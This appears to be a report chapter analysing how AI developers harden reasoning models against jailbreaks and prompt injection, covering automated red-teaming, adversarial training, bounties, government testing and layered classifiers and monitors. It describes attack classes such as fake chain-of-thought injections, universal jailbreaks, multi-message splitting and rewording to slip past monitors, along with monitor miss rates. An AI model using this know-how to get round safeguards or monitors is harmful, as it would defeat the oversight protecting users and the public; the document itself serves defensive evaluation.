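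An early version of OpenAI's GPT-Red discovered a class of direct injection that the researchers call "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, a name that suggests text made to resemble the model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, despite its ability to reason, and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining rate is far above 0.05%, so a very low average over all of GPT-Red's attacks can hide classes that still work fairly often.

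OpenAI measured the 0.05% figure in environments it had kept out of training. However, the attacker was the same one whose injections had helped to train Sol, and its own training had finished. The test therefore shows that Sol's resistance carries over to new environments, but it did not cover new attackers. An attacker trained further against Sol might well have found more injections that worked. OpenAI writes that, as it scaled up self-play, it kept finding new threats that could break existing models.

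Indirect injections succeeded much more often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), updated in August with the GPT-Red tests, describes an attacker who controlled a single message and defines the success rate as successful attacks divided by queries to the defender. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol, the most capable model, did slightly worse than the two cheaper ones. That fits poorly with the idea that better reasoning is enough for protection, although a weaker model may sometimes resist an injection only because it can't carry out the injected task.

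An older test used known injections against connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services such as email. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.649 out of 1, GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.971 and GPT-5.6 Sol 1.000. The largest gain came before GPT-5.3, the first model that OpenAI trained with GPT-Red's precursors, so GPT-Red doesn't account for all the progress. Scores rose more steadily on a harder version with attacks placed in search results and function calls, from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 0.697 for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

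*GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's card for an August update to Sol and Luna, reports tests of the models at their lowest reasoning settings. The updated Sol again scored 1.000 on the connector injections, resisting attacks that had often fooled an older model built to think before answering. The two models' scores come from different cards, and the models differ in general ability as well as in training. Still, the scores suggest that for known injections, changes in the model between 2025 and 2026 mattered more than long reasoning at the time of the request.

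OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol against jailbreak attackers that adapted over several turns of conversation. It found the model about as robust as its recent predecessors, with results especially close to those of GPT-5.5 Thinking. The August versions also performed about as well as earlier models. OpenAI warned that the evaluation was still changing and that the results were only a rough guide, but the results contain no evidence that training on GPT-Red's injections made the model harder to jailbreak.

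### Astra's robustness training against jailbreaks

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, brought a large change in jailbreak resistance. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model's safety training included adversarial training against potential jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published the same day, credits the change to "new robustness safety training techniques" but does not describe them.

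According to the card, the biology training data included real examples from use, synthetic examples, and semi-synthetic examples based on threat scenarios that covered a broad range of dangerous agents and high-risk work. These examples prepare a model for requests on harmful subjects, which may not be disguised in any particular way. OpenAI also improved its robustness training at the boundaries between refusing and answering where earlier models had been weak.

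To measure the result, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks on biology, violence and cybersecurity that attacking models, including GPT-Red, had written to get past GPT models. It switched off the classifiers that normally surround the model, so the scores measure the model alone. Each score is the percentage of attacks in which the model refused to give unsafe help. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models that OpenAI released later in September.

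| Jailbreak subject | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

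GPT-5.6 Sol resisted nearly all of GPT-Red's direct injections but refused only about 6% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks. OpenAI designed these jailbreaks to defeat earlier models, so the table exaggerates the difference between Astra and its predecessors, and the low scores are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly seriously vulnerable to jailbreaks despite its ability to reason.

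A model can score well on such a test by learning the habits of the attackers that wrote its training data. To check for this, OpenAI had a held-out attacker, which had not supplied any training data, write half the prompts in each category. It reports the halves together, but the combined score still limits how badly Astra can have done on the unfamiliar half. If $p$ is the overall refusal rate and $h$ the rate on the held-out half, then:

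$$2p-1 \;\le\; h \;\le\; 2p$$

The lower limit applies if the model refused under every attack from the familiar attackers, and the upper limit if it refused under none of them. Neither limit can fall below 0 or exceed 1. For high-risk biology, Astra's overall rate of 97.3% means it refused under at least 94.6% of the held-out attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate of 5.8% means it refused under at most 11.6%. Most of the improvement in this category must therefore extend to attacks from a model that Astra had not trained against.

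The cybersecurity scores are less informative. Astra refused in at least 83% of the held-out attacks, but GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate could be anywhere from 18% to 100%.

OpenAI used the same types of data and training for the cheaper GPT-6 models as for Astra. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of them, refused 73.8% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks, far more than the older flagship. This is hard to attribute to greater intelligence or better reasoning, so the new training is the likelier cause of the gain. OpenAI cautions that Luna's higher scores may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse more, including legitimate requests. Astra also over-refused slightly more in biology, avoiding it on 97.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

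OpenAI also ran a harder test, in which attackers could read each answer and change their approach over several turns. The model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the attacker's attempts. Passing gets much harder as the number of attempts grows, since a model that withstands 99% of independent attempts will withstand a hundred in a row only about 37% of the time. Astra did better than earlier models. OpenAI used none of these attackers in training and describes them as "quite different" from the ones it trained on.

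This is better evidence of generalisation than the fixed prompts, because the attackers could respond to the model they faced. But OpenAI derived these attackers from its own red-teaming exercises, so they may share assumptions with the training attackers that an outsider wouldn't. OpenAI's searches before release found further jailbreaks that elicited help with developing exploits, and the company added mitigations for them.

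### Two measurements of Astra's resistance to injection

OpenAI continued to scale up the GPT-Red method against prompt injection. In the company's own test of indirect injections, resistance rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so the rate of successful attacks fell by a factor of about 18. Resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%.

Gray Swan, a company that develops automated red-teaming tools, collaborated with OpenAI on an outside test. The test used 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's prompt injection arenas in early 2026, on coding, computer use and tool use tasks. An agent that followed the planted instructions might steal or destroy data, or make an unauthorised payment. The attacks' estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

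The 8.5% and 0.21% figures measure different things. OpenAI's figure is the share of single attempts that succeeded. Gray Swan's, as OpenAI explains it, is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the kinds of harmful behaviour tested. Gray Swan's measure is more relevant to an attacker who can send the same person many emails and needs only one to work.

Repetition can't explain the whole difference, though. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds is never more than 15 times the average chance for a single attempt:

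$$15 \times 0.21\% = 3.15\%$$

If Gray Swan's attacks had been only as effective as GPT-Red's, the estimate for Astra should have been about 3% at most. The actual estimate of 8.5% means that attempts succeeded at least 0.57% of the time on average, nearly three times as often as in OpenAI's test. Differences between the scenarios may explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that OpenAI had trained Astra against GPT-Red, while Gray Swan's attacks came from elsewhere.

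Attack success fell by a factor of 18 in OpenAI's test and by a factor of about three in Gray Swan's. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because Gray Swan's measure counts several successes on the same weak point only once. But they too suggest that Astra's training protected the model against outsiders' attacks, though less well than the internal figures imply.

Gray Swan's result may also overstate the effect of the training. The tested version of Astra had some safeguards enabled, so part of its resistance may have come from those rather than from the model itself. The attacks dated from April 2026 or earlier, before either model was released, so presumably none were designed for Astra. An attacker who could study Astra's replies and adjust might succeed more often.

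### Google's training of Gemini

Google faced the same problem once Gemini could read a user's emails and documents and act through other software. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how an adversary can hide instructions in untrusted data and cause the model to mishandle the user's information or permissions. In a post introducing the paper, Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledges that models sometimes struggle to tell a user's real instructions from commands in the material they retrieve. Zaremba and colleagues did not claim that reasoning would enable models to make this distinction.

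According to SecurityWeek, Google DeepMind set up a continuous process to find indirect injections and fine-tune the model not to respond to them. Atlas was also trained on attacks found by searching for them. The magazine credits Google's process for the greater resilience of Gemini 2.5, a family of models that can reason before answering. Its account concerns indirect injections and is not evidence that Google trained Gemini against jailbreaks in the same way.

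A year later, Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, said that indirect prompt injection is not a technical problem one can solve and move on from, because the models, their uses and the attacks all keep changing.

Google's account makes it less likely that training on injections is specific to OpenAI. But two companies are too few to represent the whole industry, and their accounts don't cover how Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI train their reasoning models.

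### Whether anyone still has to foresee the attack

OpenAI's practice can support two conclusions about anticipating attacks. The company may still anticipate them as much as ever but have automated the work. Or training on enough varied attacks may now make a model so generally resistant that neither people nor machines need to foresee any particular one.

The case for automation is easier to make, because OpenAI's automated attackers look for particular injections that work, and the company trains its models on them, if possible before anyone uses them in a real attack. This is anticipation in the ordinary sense, even if no employee thought of the attacks. The amount of compute OpenAI used for GPT-Red also suggests that it did not expect longer reasoning to make this work unnecessary. OpenAI may have been overcautious, but the attackers found real weaknesses in its reasoning models.

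The evidence for general resistance is now stronger, at least for jailbreaks. Astra could not have reached its scores on the biology prompts without substantial success against the held-out attacker, and the adaptive attackers were also new to the model. Gray Swan's test suggests that resistance to injections also transfers to some extent. If this continues, OpenAI may be able to stop worrying about each new way of disguising an attack and concentrate on keeping its training attacks varied.

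Earlier models are a reason for caution. OpenAI had used GPT-Red's precursors in training every production model from GPT-5.3 onwards, but the company reports that GPT-Red could break nearly all the models it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. Resistance to the earlier attackers had not extended to a stronger one. Astra may resist stronger attackers too, or its developers may not yet have built one that can break it. The best test would be a new attacker, built outside OpenAI and trained against Astra itself with a large budget.

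Complete success on that test would show that the developer no longer has to predict the exact form of attacks. This would be a large practical gain, and it would greatly weaken the objection that nobody can list every attack in $T$. It would not show that reasoning can replace attack data, because Astra would still have trained on many attacks. A developer who stopped adversarial training because of this result would be removing the probable source of the gain.

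People still have to anticipate some features of attacks. GPT-Red's researchers decide which parts of a scenario the attacker controls and what counts as a failure. In the tests reported for GPT-5.6, GPT-Red controlled a single message. A real attacker might split the instructions between an email and a shared document, each harmless by itself. A model trained on single messages might resist this too, but the single-message tests can't show whether it would. Choosing threat models requires broader anticipation than collecting examples of disguised attacks, but it is probably easier, because there are far fewer places where an attacker can write than things an attacker can write there.

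OpenAI credits reasoning with part of its models' resistance to attacks. According to the Astra card, reasoning lets the models follow specific guidelines and better resist attempts to get round safety rules. The card also describes training Astra to think through difficult situations, including how to recognise and withstand a prompt injection. OpenAI is therefore using knowledge of attacks to improve reasoning, which fits the view that such knowledge and reasoning strengthen each other. Comparisons between releases can't confirm that view, because reasoning, attack data and general ability changed together.

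## How red-team findings are collected and used

The attacks in OpenAI's accounts of adversarial training come largely from other models, but people also find attacks before and after a release, and the developer must decide how to handle each one. Suppose a contractor discovers that a model will explain how to forge a prescription if the user presents the request as a training exercise for pharmacists. The developer must first establish whether the answer breaks a rule. *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), an OpenAI post about the company's methods around the time of o1, describes how staff check whether each example violates an existing policy or whether the company needs a new one.

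If the answer does break a rule, the developer can use the attack in several ways:

- add it to the model's training data, probably with many variations, so that the model learns to refuse
- train or adjust a classifier to block the request or the answer
- keep it as a regression test, a check on later versions that the old attack still fails
- count it in a published success rate and do nothing else

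Training on an attack or blocking it with a classifier counts as anticipation if the developer does it before anyone uses the attack outside the tests. If the attack came from real use, the same work is a repair, though it also prepares the system for later attempts. Counting the attack is only measurement, and a regression test contributes to anticipation only when a failure leads the developer to fix the system or delay the release.

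Developers rarely publish the history of a single attack, but they do describe how they use red-team findings. In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic says it gives approved hackers a special version of its model so that it can "monitor and train on their jailbreak efforts". It doesn't specify whether it uses these efforts to train Claude, the classifiers around it, or both. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 and its classifiers separately, so that an attack that worked on one would be less likely to work on the other. It used jailbreaks found by contracted testers to improve its policies and the safeguards around the model.

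The repairs OpenAI describes making in response to these findings were to other parts of the system, not to how long the model reasons, which suggests that longer reasoning alone was not enough. But the testers attacked the whole product, so some of the weaknesses may have been in the classifiers and not in the model's own judgement.

### Why the attacks have to vary

Developers who train on red-team findings need examples of many different kinds of attack. If a prescription attack framed as a pharmacist's exercise appears a thousand times with different drugs, the model may learn to refuse pharmacists' exercises but remain just as vulnerable to harmful requests framed as screenplays. Automated attackers can make this worse, because reinforcement learning rewards them for repeating whatever worked before.

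In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried to train an attacker that would keep changing its approach. The attacker targeted GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, so the work is part of the history of OpenAI's methods but is not evidence about reasoning models.

The researchers split the job in two. A language model first wrote a long list of goals, each with its own test of success. For the goal of getting advice on embezzling money, the test would ask whether the reply explained in detail how to do it. The attacker then made several attempts at each goal and earned a reward for differing from its earlier attempts. For a new attempt $p_T$, the reward for variety was:

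$$R_{\text{div}} = 1-\max_{t<T}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\,\phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big)$$

Here $\phi_{\text{style}}(p)$ is a numerical representation of a prompt with the part that reflects its goal removed, so the attacker gets credit for changing the trick but not for changing the subject. The function $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how alike two representations are. The maximum picks out the most similar earlier attempt, so the attacker can't earn much by alternating between two tricks. The researchers multiplied this reward by the reward for success, so an original attack that failed earned very little.

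In the jailbreak experiment, an attack counted as successful if an automatic moderation system flagged GPT-4 Turbo's reply as unsafe. Higher variety scores mean the attacks were less alike.

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with an example, no further training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success (with a penalty for length) | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
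| Also given generated goals and examples | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Also rewarded for changing style over several attempts | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The attacker rewarded mainly for success used nearly the same trick every time. The full method succeeded somewhat less often but produced much more varied attacks, which is a worthwhile trade-off for a developer who wants training data. But the results differed a lot between training runs, and the moderation system used a loose standard for success. When the researchers instead checked whether the reply had fulfilled the particular goal, the success rate of the attackers trained over several attempts fell to 3%. These attackers had mostly learned to get unsafe replies regardless of the goal, so a collection of their attacks could look varied and still miss most of the harms on the developer's list.

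Beutel and colleagues argue that varied attacks are useful for training, but they did not train a defender on such attacks in their main experiments. OpenAI later did so with GPT-Red.

### Hired testers and government institutes

The first GPT-5 system card described more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 outside testers, or roughly twelve hours each, according to VentureBeat. Such totals are a poor measure of how hard a model is to break, because a few skilled people can achieve more than a large group of occasional testers.

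The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in only six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final version resisted the attack.

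UK AISI also tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs between them. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

These results are strong evidence that models still need preparation even when they can reason. GPT-5.6 could reason, and OpenAI had trained it against jailbreaks and added classifiers, but skilled testers still got through. OpenAI gave the testers the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and real-time classifier verdicts, which an ordinary attacker wouldn't have. An outsider would probably need longer, although a determined one might have months to try.

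Four private firms also attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch. For Astra, OpenAI again used four private firms, and none found a jailbreak that met its criteria. To qualify, an attack had to obtain help that the policies forbid, and OpenAI then measured how much the attack reduced the model's ability to do the work.

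Astra may be harder to break, which would fit its much better scores on jailbreak tests. But a result of zero also depends on the testers' skill and on where OpenAI set the threshold. The system card names no government institute in Astra's jailbreak testing, so there is no direct comparison with UK AISI's results on GPT-5.6.

Anthropic has worked with UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). Their testers found blind spots in Anthropic's filters, and the company then improved the filters. According to Anthropic, the collaboration also produced an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak step by step until it became an effective universal one. Anthropic said it was using this jailbreak to improve its safeguards.

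Some outside testing has a different purpose. The GPT-5.5 system card lists evaluations by US CAISI of the model's biology and cybersecurity capabilities. Such tests help OpenAI decide how much protection a model needs, but they don't prepare it for any particular attack.

### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

A developer can also pay people to report attacks. Anthropic has run a bounty programme for biological questions since May 2025 through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. It pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and smaller amounts for attacks that work on fewer questions. By February 2026, the programme had averaged more than 100 active hackers a month.

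The hackers try to obtain informative answers to eight harmful questions that the classifiers should block, and an automated system judges the answers. One of the programme's aims, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), is to find universal jailbreaks in systems with ASL-3 protections, the company's enhanced safeguards. To succeed, a hacker has to defeat both the classifiers and Claude, so the results reflect the security of the complete system more than the protection Claude's reasoning provides.

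Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because it expects that a non-expert building a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. An attack that worked on only one question, or made the model much less competent, would be of limited use. The company admits it isn't certain of this. Someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help.

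Bounties also reach only those who want to report what they find. Participants in Anthropic's program must sign a confidentiality agreement, and someone with a working jailbreak might prefer to sell or keep it. The company therefore hires firms to search criminal markets, partly to learn whether jailbreaks sell for more than it pays in bounties.

OpenAI and Anthropic continue to seek new attacks on their reasoning models through bounty programmes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card describes a programme for biology. Anthropic has since announced a programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in its Fable 5 model, along with a proposal for rating the severity of jailbreaks. An Anthropic system card also describes a live bounty for prompt injection across several ways of using the model.

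### Trying the old attacks again

A repair may stop working when a developer retrains the model or changes a classifier. Two days before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) promised regression tests to ensure that all the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods "remain covered". It also announced a new wave of attacks by the company's latest automated red-teamers.

The system card describes the results slightly more cautiously, reporting no "material regressions" on the historical jailbreaks OpenAI evaluated. OpenAI tried earlier cybersecurity jailbreaks on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model turns known software flaws into working attacks, and none produced an exploit that counted. Systematic variations on established attacks also failed. The new jailbreaks that OpenAI had to mitigate came from its searches for new techniques.

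One would expect this pattern if preparation protects a system against known attacks and their close variations but not against everything else. The failure of the variations matters most, because a system that had only memorised the old prompts would probably have let some variations through. The tests covered the model and its outer safeguards together, so they don't show which part had generalised.

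OpenAI devotes a lot of computation to these searches. For GPT-5.6, it reported more than 700,000 hours on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, about what 80 such chips could do in a year. For Astra, it estimated 200,000 hours, but that figure covers only one measured portion of the work and excludes the computation used by the attacking models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI searched less. OpenAI's attackers had also become more efficient, and they could read Astra's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies.

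The GPT-5.6 card gives results for an attack before and after OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak from its automated search and tested it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attacker initially succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI added more mitigations, the rate fell to zero.

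OpenAI's mitigations clearly worked on that jailbreak. But OpenAI chose them after seeing the attack, so their success can't show how many attacks would have succeeded without the whole programme. To estimate that number, a developer would have to have new attackers test versions of the same system with and without the mitigations. Counts of past findings can't replace this test, because testers change their methods as the safeguards change.

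Google's closest equivalent is its continuous search for indirect prompt injections, the results of which it uses to train Gemini. VentureBeat reports that Google claims in the Gemini 3 model card that the model resists prompt injection better than earlier models, but doesn't give absolute attack success rates for each way of using it. Knowing the relative improvement still helps Google's engineers, but outsiders can't tell from it how often attacks succeed.

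### Repairs after release

OpenAI writes in the Astra card that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model based on deep learning. It says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. It runs a round-the-clock response programme to investigate new jailbreaks and is working with other companies on a common system for rating them. These arrangements suggest that OpenAI does not expect Astra's reasoning to defeat every new attack, though it may still believe that reasoning makes successful attacks rarer.

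When deciding how to respond to a jailbreak, Anthropic considers whether it is publicly known, how well it preserves the model's abilities, how many questions it works on, what a fix would require, and how the fix would affect legitimate users. Before making significant changes to its classifiers, the company generally runs a separate bounty to test the new version.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak against its upgraded classifiers since their launch in May 2025. Bounty hunters and outside red-teamers had found some privately, and the company had patched all but the most recent. Many of these exploited overlapping weaknesses, so Anthropic thinks patching known jailbreaks may also block some that nobody has found. This is plausible and resembles the result of OpenAI's tests with variations.

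However, the repairs took longer than Anthropic had hoped, and an attacker who found the same weakness could have used it in the meantime. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentator's summary of the company's next report, Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. A bounty built around eight questions and a special version of the model might not reveal a gap elsewhere in the product.

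## The classifiers developers describe around their reasoning models

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI relies on the model alone to refuse. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme have to get past its classifiers as well as Claude, and OpenAI has described separate checks on its reasoning models since o1. A developer who thought deliberation was enough could save money and annoy fewer users by switching these checks off. But a classifier can recognise a subject without anticipating any form of attack, so it counts against the claim about reasoning mainly if the developer needs it to stop attacks that get past the model. What each classifier reads, which subjects it covers and what it does when it detects one therefore matter more than whether it exists.

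### From moderation filters to a monitor that reasons

OpenAI briefly describes its protections for o1 in the model's December 2024 system card. It filtered dangerous material out of the training data, trained the model to refuse, and suspended users who misused it. It also ran moderation classifiers and monitoring between the model and the user "to warn or block unsafe use". OpenAI already used moderation models for the most egregious content before it had reasoning models, so it may have kept them mostly out of habit.

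A test in the same card suggests a better reason. Gray Swan invited people to jailbreak o1 in its public arena, and 6% of their attempts to get violent or self-harm content through text succeeded, compared with about 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI attributes the higher rate to o1 giving longer and more detailed answers once an attacker got past its refusals. A reasoning model may therefore refuse more often but do more harm when it fails to refuse. OpenAI counted an attempt as successful if its own moderation classifier scored the reply above a set threshold. Filtering replies with the same classifier and threshold would have blocked every successful attempt, though perhaps some harmless replies too.

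OpenAI built a more specialised monitor for o3 and o4-mini, which were released in April 2025. Dataconomy's *OpenAI voegt dreigingsfilter toe aan zijn slimste modellen* (2025) describes the monitor as running on top of the two models and trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies. To develop it, red-teamers spent about 1,000 hours flagging unsafe conversations about biological risks. When the monitor detects a prompt about dangerous biological or chemical material, it instructs the model to withhold advice, according to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*.

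In a simulated test, the monitor blocked 98.7% of risky prompts. CADE reports that OpenAI admitted the test did not account for users who reword a blocked prompt and try again, a gap that human oversight was meant to cover. If each rewording had an independent 1.3% chance of getting past the monitor, someone who tried fifty would have about a 48% chance of getting at least one through, although the model itself might still refuse.

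In OpenAI's own tests, o3 seemed to have little need for classifiers. OpenAI reports that o3 gave safe replies to 97% of StrongREJECT prompts and to all the jailbreaks collected from human red-teamers. On a test of long questions about making biological weapons, the release versions of o3 and o4-mini refused every question about operational planning. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, also did not require a full set of safeguards, because neither model had reached "High" capability in any category.

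OpenAI added protections anyway. It thought its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and expected them to reach that point soon. The monitor was therefore partly preparation for more dangerous models. Its use also suggests that OpenAI did not take near-perfect scores on known jailbreaks as proof that o3 would withstand new ones.

The monitor was itself a reasoning system, so OpenAI was still relying on deliberation as a defence, but now in a second model as well. A separate monitor might be harder to manipulate because it has only one task and doesn't have to satisfy a user, but it still has to read text that an attacker wrote.

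### Crossing the High threshold

ChatGPT agent, a July 2025 system that browses and acts for the user, was the first model OpenAI classified as High for biological risk. The threshold for High is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating severe biological harm. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* quotes the system card, in which OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and described the decision as precautionary. *GPT Agent is standing by* quotes OpenAI's announcement, which listed "always-on classifiers and reasoning monitors" among the agent's safeguards.

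IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* reports that the system monitored prompts and actions in real time. If it flagged a prompt, it halted the task and began a second review. Stopping the task matters as much as hiding the answer because an agent may be about to place an order or run a program.

*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, gives separate figures for the model and the monitor. OpenAI's training prevented bad outputs on 88% of inputs in one test set and 97% in another, while the monitor scored 84% on a different set. The review calls both defences moderately robust and warns that sophisticated users might get past them more often. The figures can't be compared directly because the test sets differ, but neither defence looked strong enough to make the other redundant.

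The next month, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 system, the same High classification in biology and chemistry, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5*. In February 2026, it gave GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, a High classification in cybersecurity. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March, was the first general-purpose model with protections for High capability in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The table of contents in the card for GPT-5.5, released in April, lists a conversation monitor, enforcement against accounts, and special access for trusted users among the cyber safeguards.

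OpenAI extended its specialised monitors to a new subject when it judged that a model was capable enough to do serious harm there, not when it found that the model had become worse at refusing. Reasoning helps make these models capable, so although it might also help a model refuse, it gives OpenAI more reason to guard against the model's failures.

### How a message passes through GPT-5.6's monitors

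The GPT-5.6 card describes the monitors in much more detail. When a user asks for help with a failed laboratory experiment, for example, a fast classifier checks whether the conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. It does not assess the user's intent. Most conversations, such as those about recipes or cover letters, should receive no further checks.

If the classifier flags the subject, a slower model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner checks the reply. OpenAI trained it to sort replies into a taxonomy of threats, and it blocks any reply that falls into a high-risk category. Using two models saves computation because only the small, fast classifier has to examine every message. But an attacker who disguises a dangerous subject may avoid the safety reasoner altogether, so the fast classifier has to be good at recognising such disguises.

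OpenAI added activation classifiers to Sol and Terra, but not Luna. These classifiers monitor patterns in the model's internal activations as it writes. If a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The reply then either resumes or ends. OpenAI uses this system for higher-risk cases and has to train the classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ.

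Activation classifiers might help against attackers who have the model encode its answer to evade an output filter. The model still has to work out what to encode, so its activations may reveal the subject. But OpenAI doesn't claim this advantage in the card, and an attacker might find prompts that disguise the activations too.

When a reply is blocked in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user can retry the prompt on a less capable model. If an account repeatedly sets off the monitors, OpenAI may run a deeper automated review and sometimes have a person review it too. The company may then tighten the blocking on the account, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account.

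The card also reports recall, the share of dangerous examples that the monitors caught. OpenAI chose difficult examples, some from real use and some synthetic, so the figures don't measure recall on ordinary traffic.

| Subject | From the prompt | From the reply | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figure presumably counts an example as caught if the monitors flagged either the prompt or the reply. If mistakes on prompts and replies were independent, the share missed overall would be the product of the two separate shares. For biology that would be:

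$$(1-0.877)\times(1-0.897)\approx 1.3\%$$

The actual share was 5.2%, four times what independence would give. For cybersecurity, independence would give about 5%, but the actual share was 19.4%. Examples that are hard to recognise from the prompt evidently tend to be hard to recognise from the reply too. In cybersecurity, checking prompts as well as replies added less than one percentage point, perhaps because many legitimate security tasks look like attacks in both the prompt and the reply.

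OpenAI also writes that, for GPT-5.6, it improved the monitoring system's coverage of universal jailbreaks found through automated red-teaming. At least part of this outer layer is therefore built to detect forms of attack as well as subjects.

### What OpenAI kept for Astra

GPT-6 Astra would be the natural model to remove classifiers from first if better refusals made them unnecessary. OpenAI reports that, on a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks and without the production safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the time (53.9% to 64.1%), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

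OpenAI describes three layers of protection against cyber misuse: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection and disruption after the conversation. For Astra, it kept the topical classifier, the safety reasoner and the activation classifiers. For accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, it added monitoring that uses more context to detect abuse that no single message reveals, and a stricter policy for Astra that rules out most dual-use work, which has both defensive and offensive uses.

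The broader context helps against attackers who ask a series of innocent-looking questions and collect the permitted answers. A model cannot stop them by reasoning about a single request. OpenAI includes such divided workflows in its threat model, even when they are spread over several accounts.

SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, used its own questions to test Astra with safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. The 17% it didn't refuse may not all be failures by OpenAI's standards, which may differ from SecureBio's. The test also doesn't distinguish Astra's own refusals from blocks by the classifiers.

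OpenAI runs a separate monitor on Astra's chain of thought and actions to check whether the model exceeds its user's instructions, rather than whether users are seeking dangerous help.

The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models of the same names. Luna, OpenAI's fastest and cheapest model, has the two-stage monitor but not the activation classifiers, as described for GPT-5.6. OpenAI thus varies the protection with the model's capability.

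### Anthropic and other developers

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4, a model that can reason at length before it answers. The protections include the biology classifiers that participants in its bug bounty program try to bypass. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has kept separate classifiers through several generations of reasoning models.

*OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum Group, reports that Anthropic and Google have also put the most cyber-capable configurations of their recent models behind separate access tiers. An access tier limits who can use an ability and need not involve a classifier, so this is only weak evidence about how Google filters Gemini's prompts and replies.

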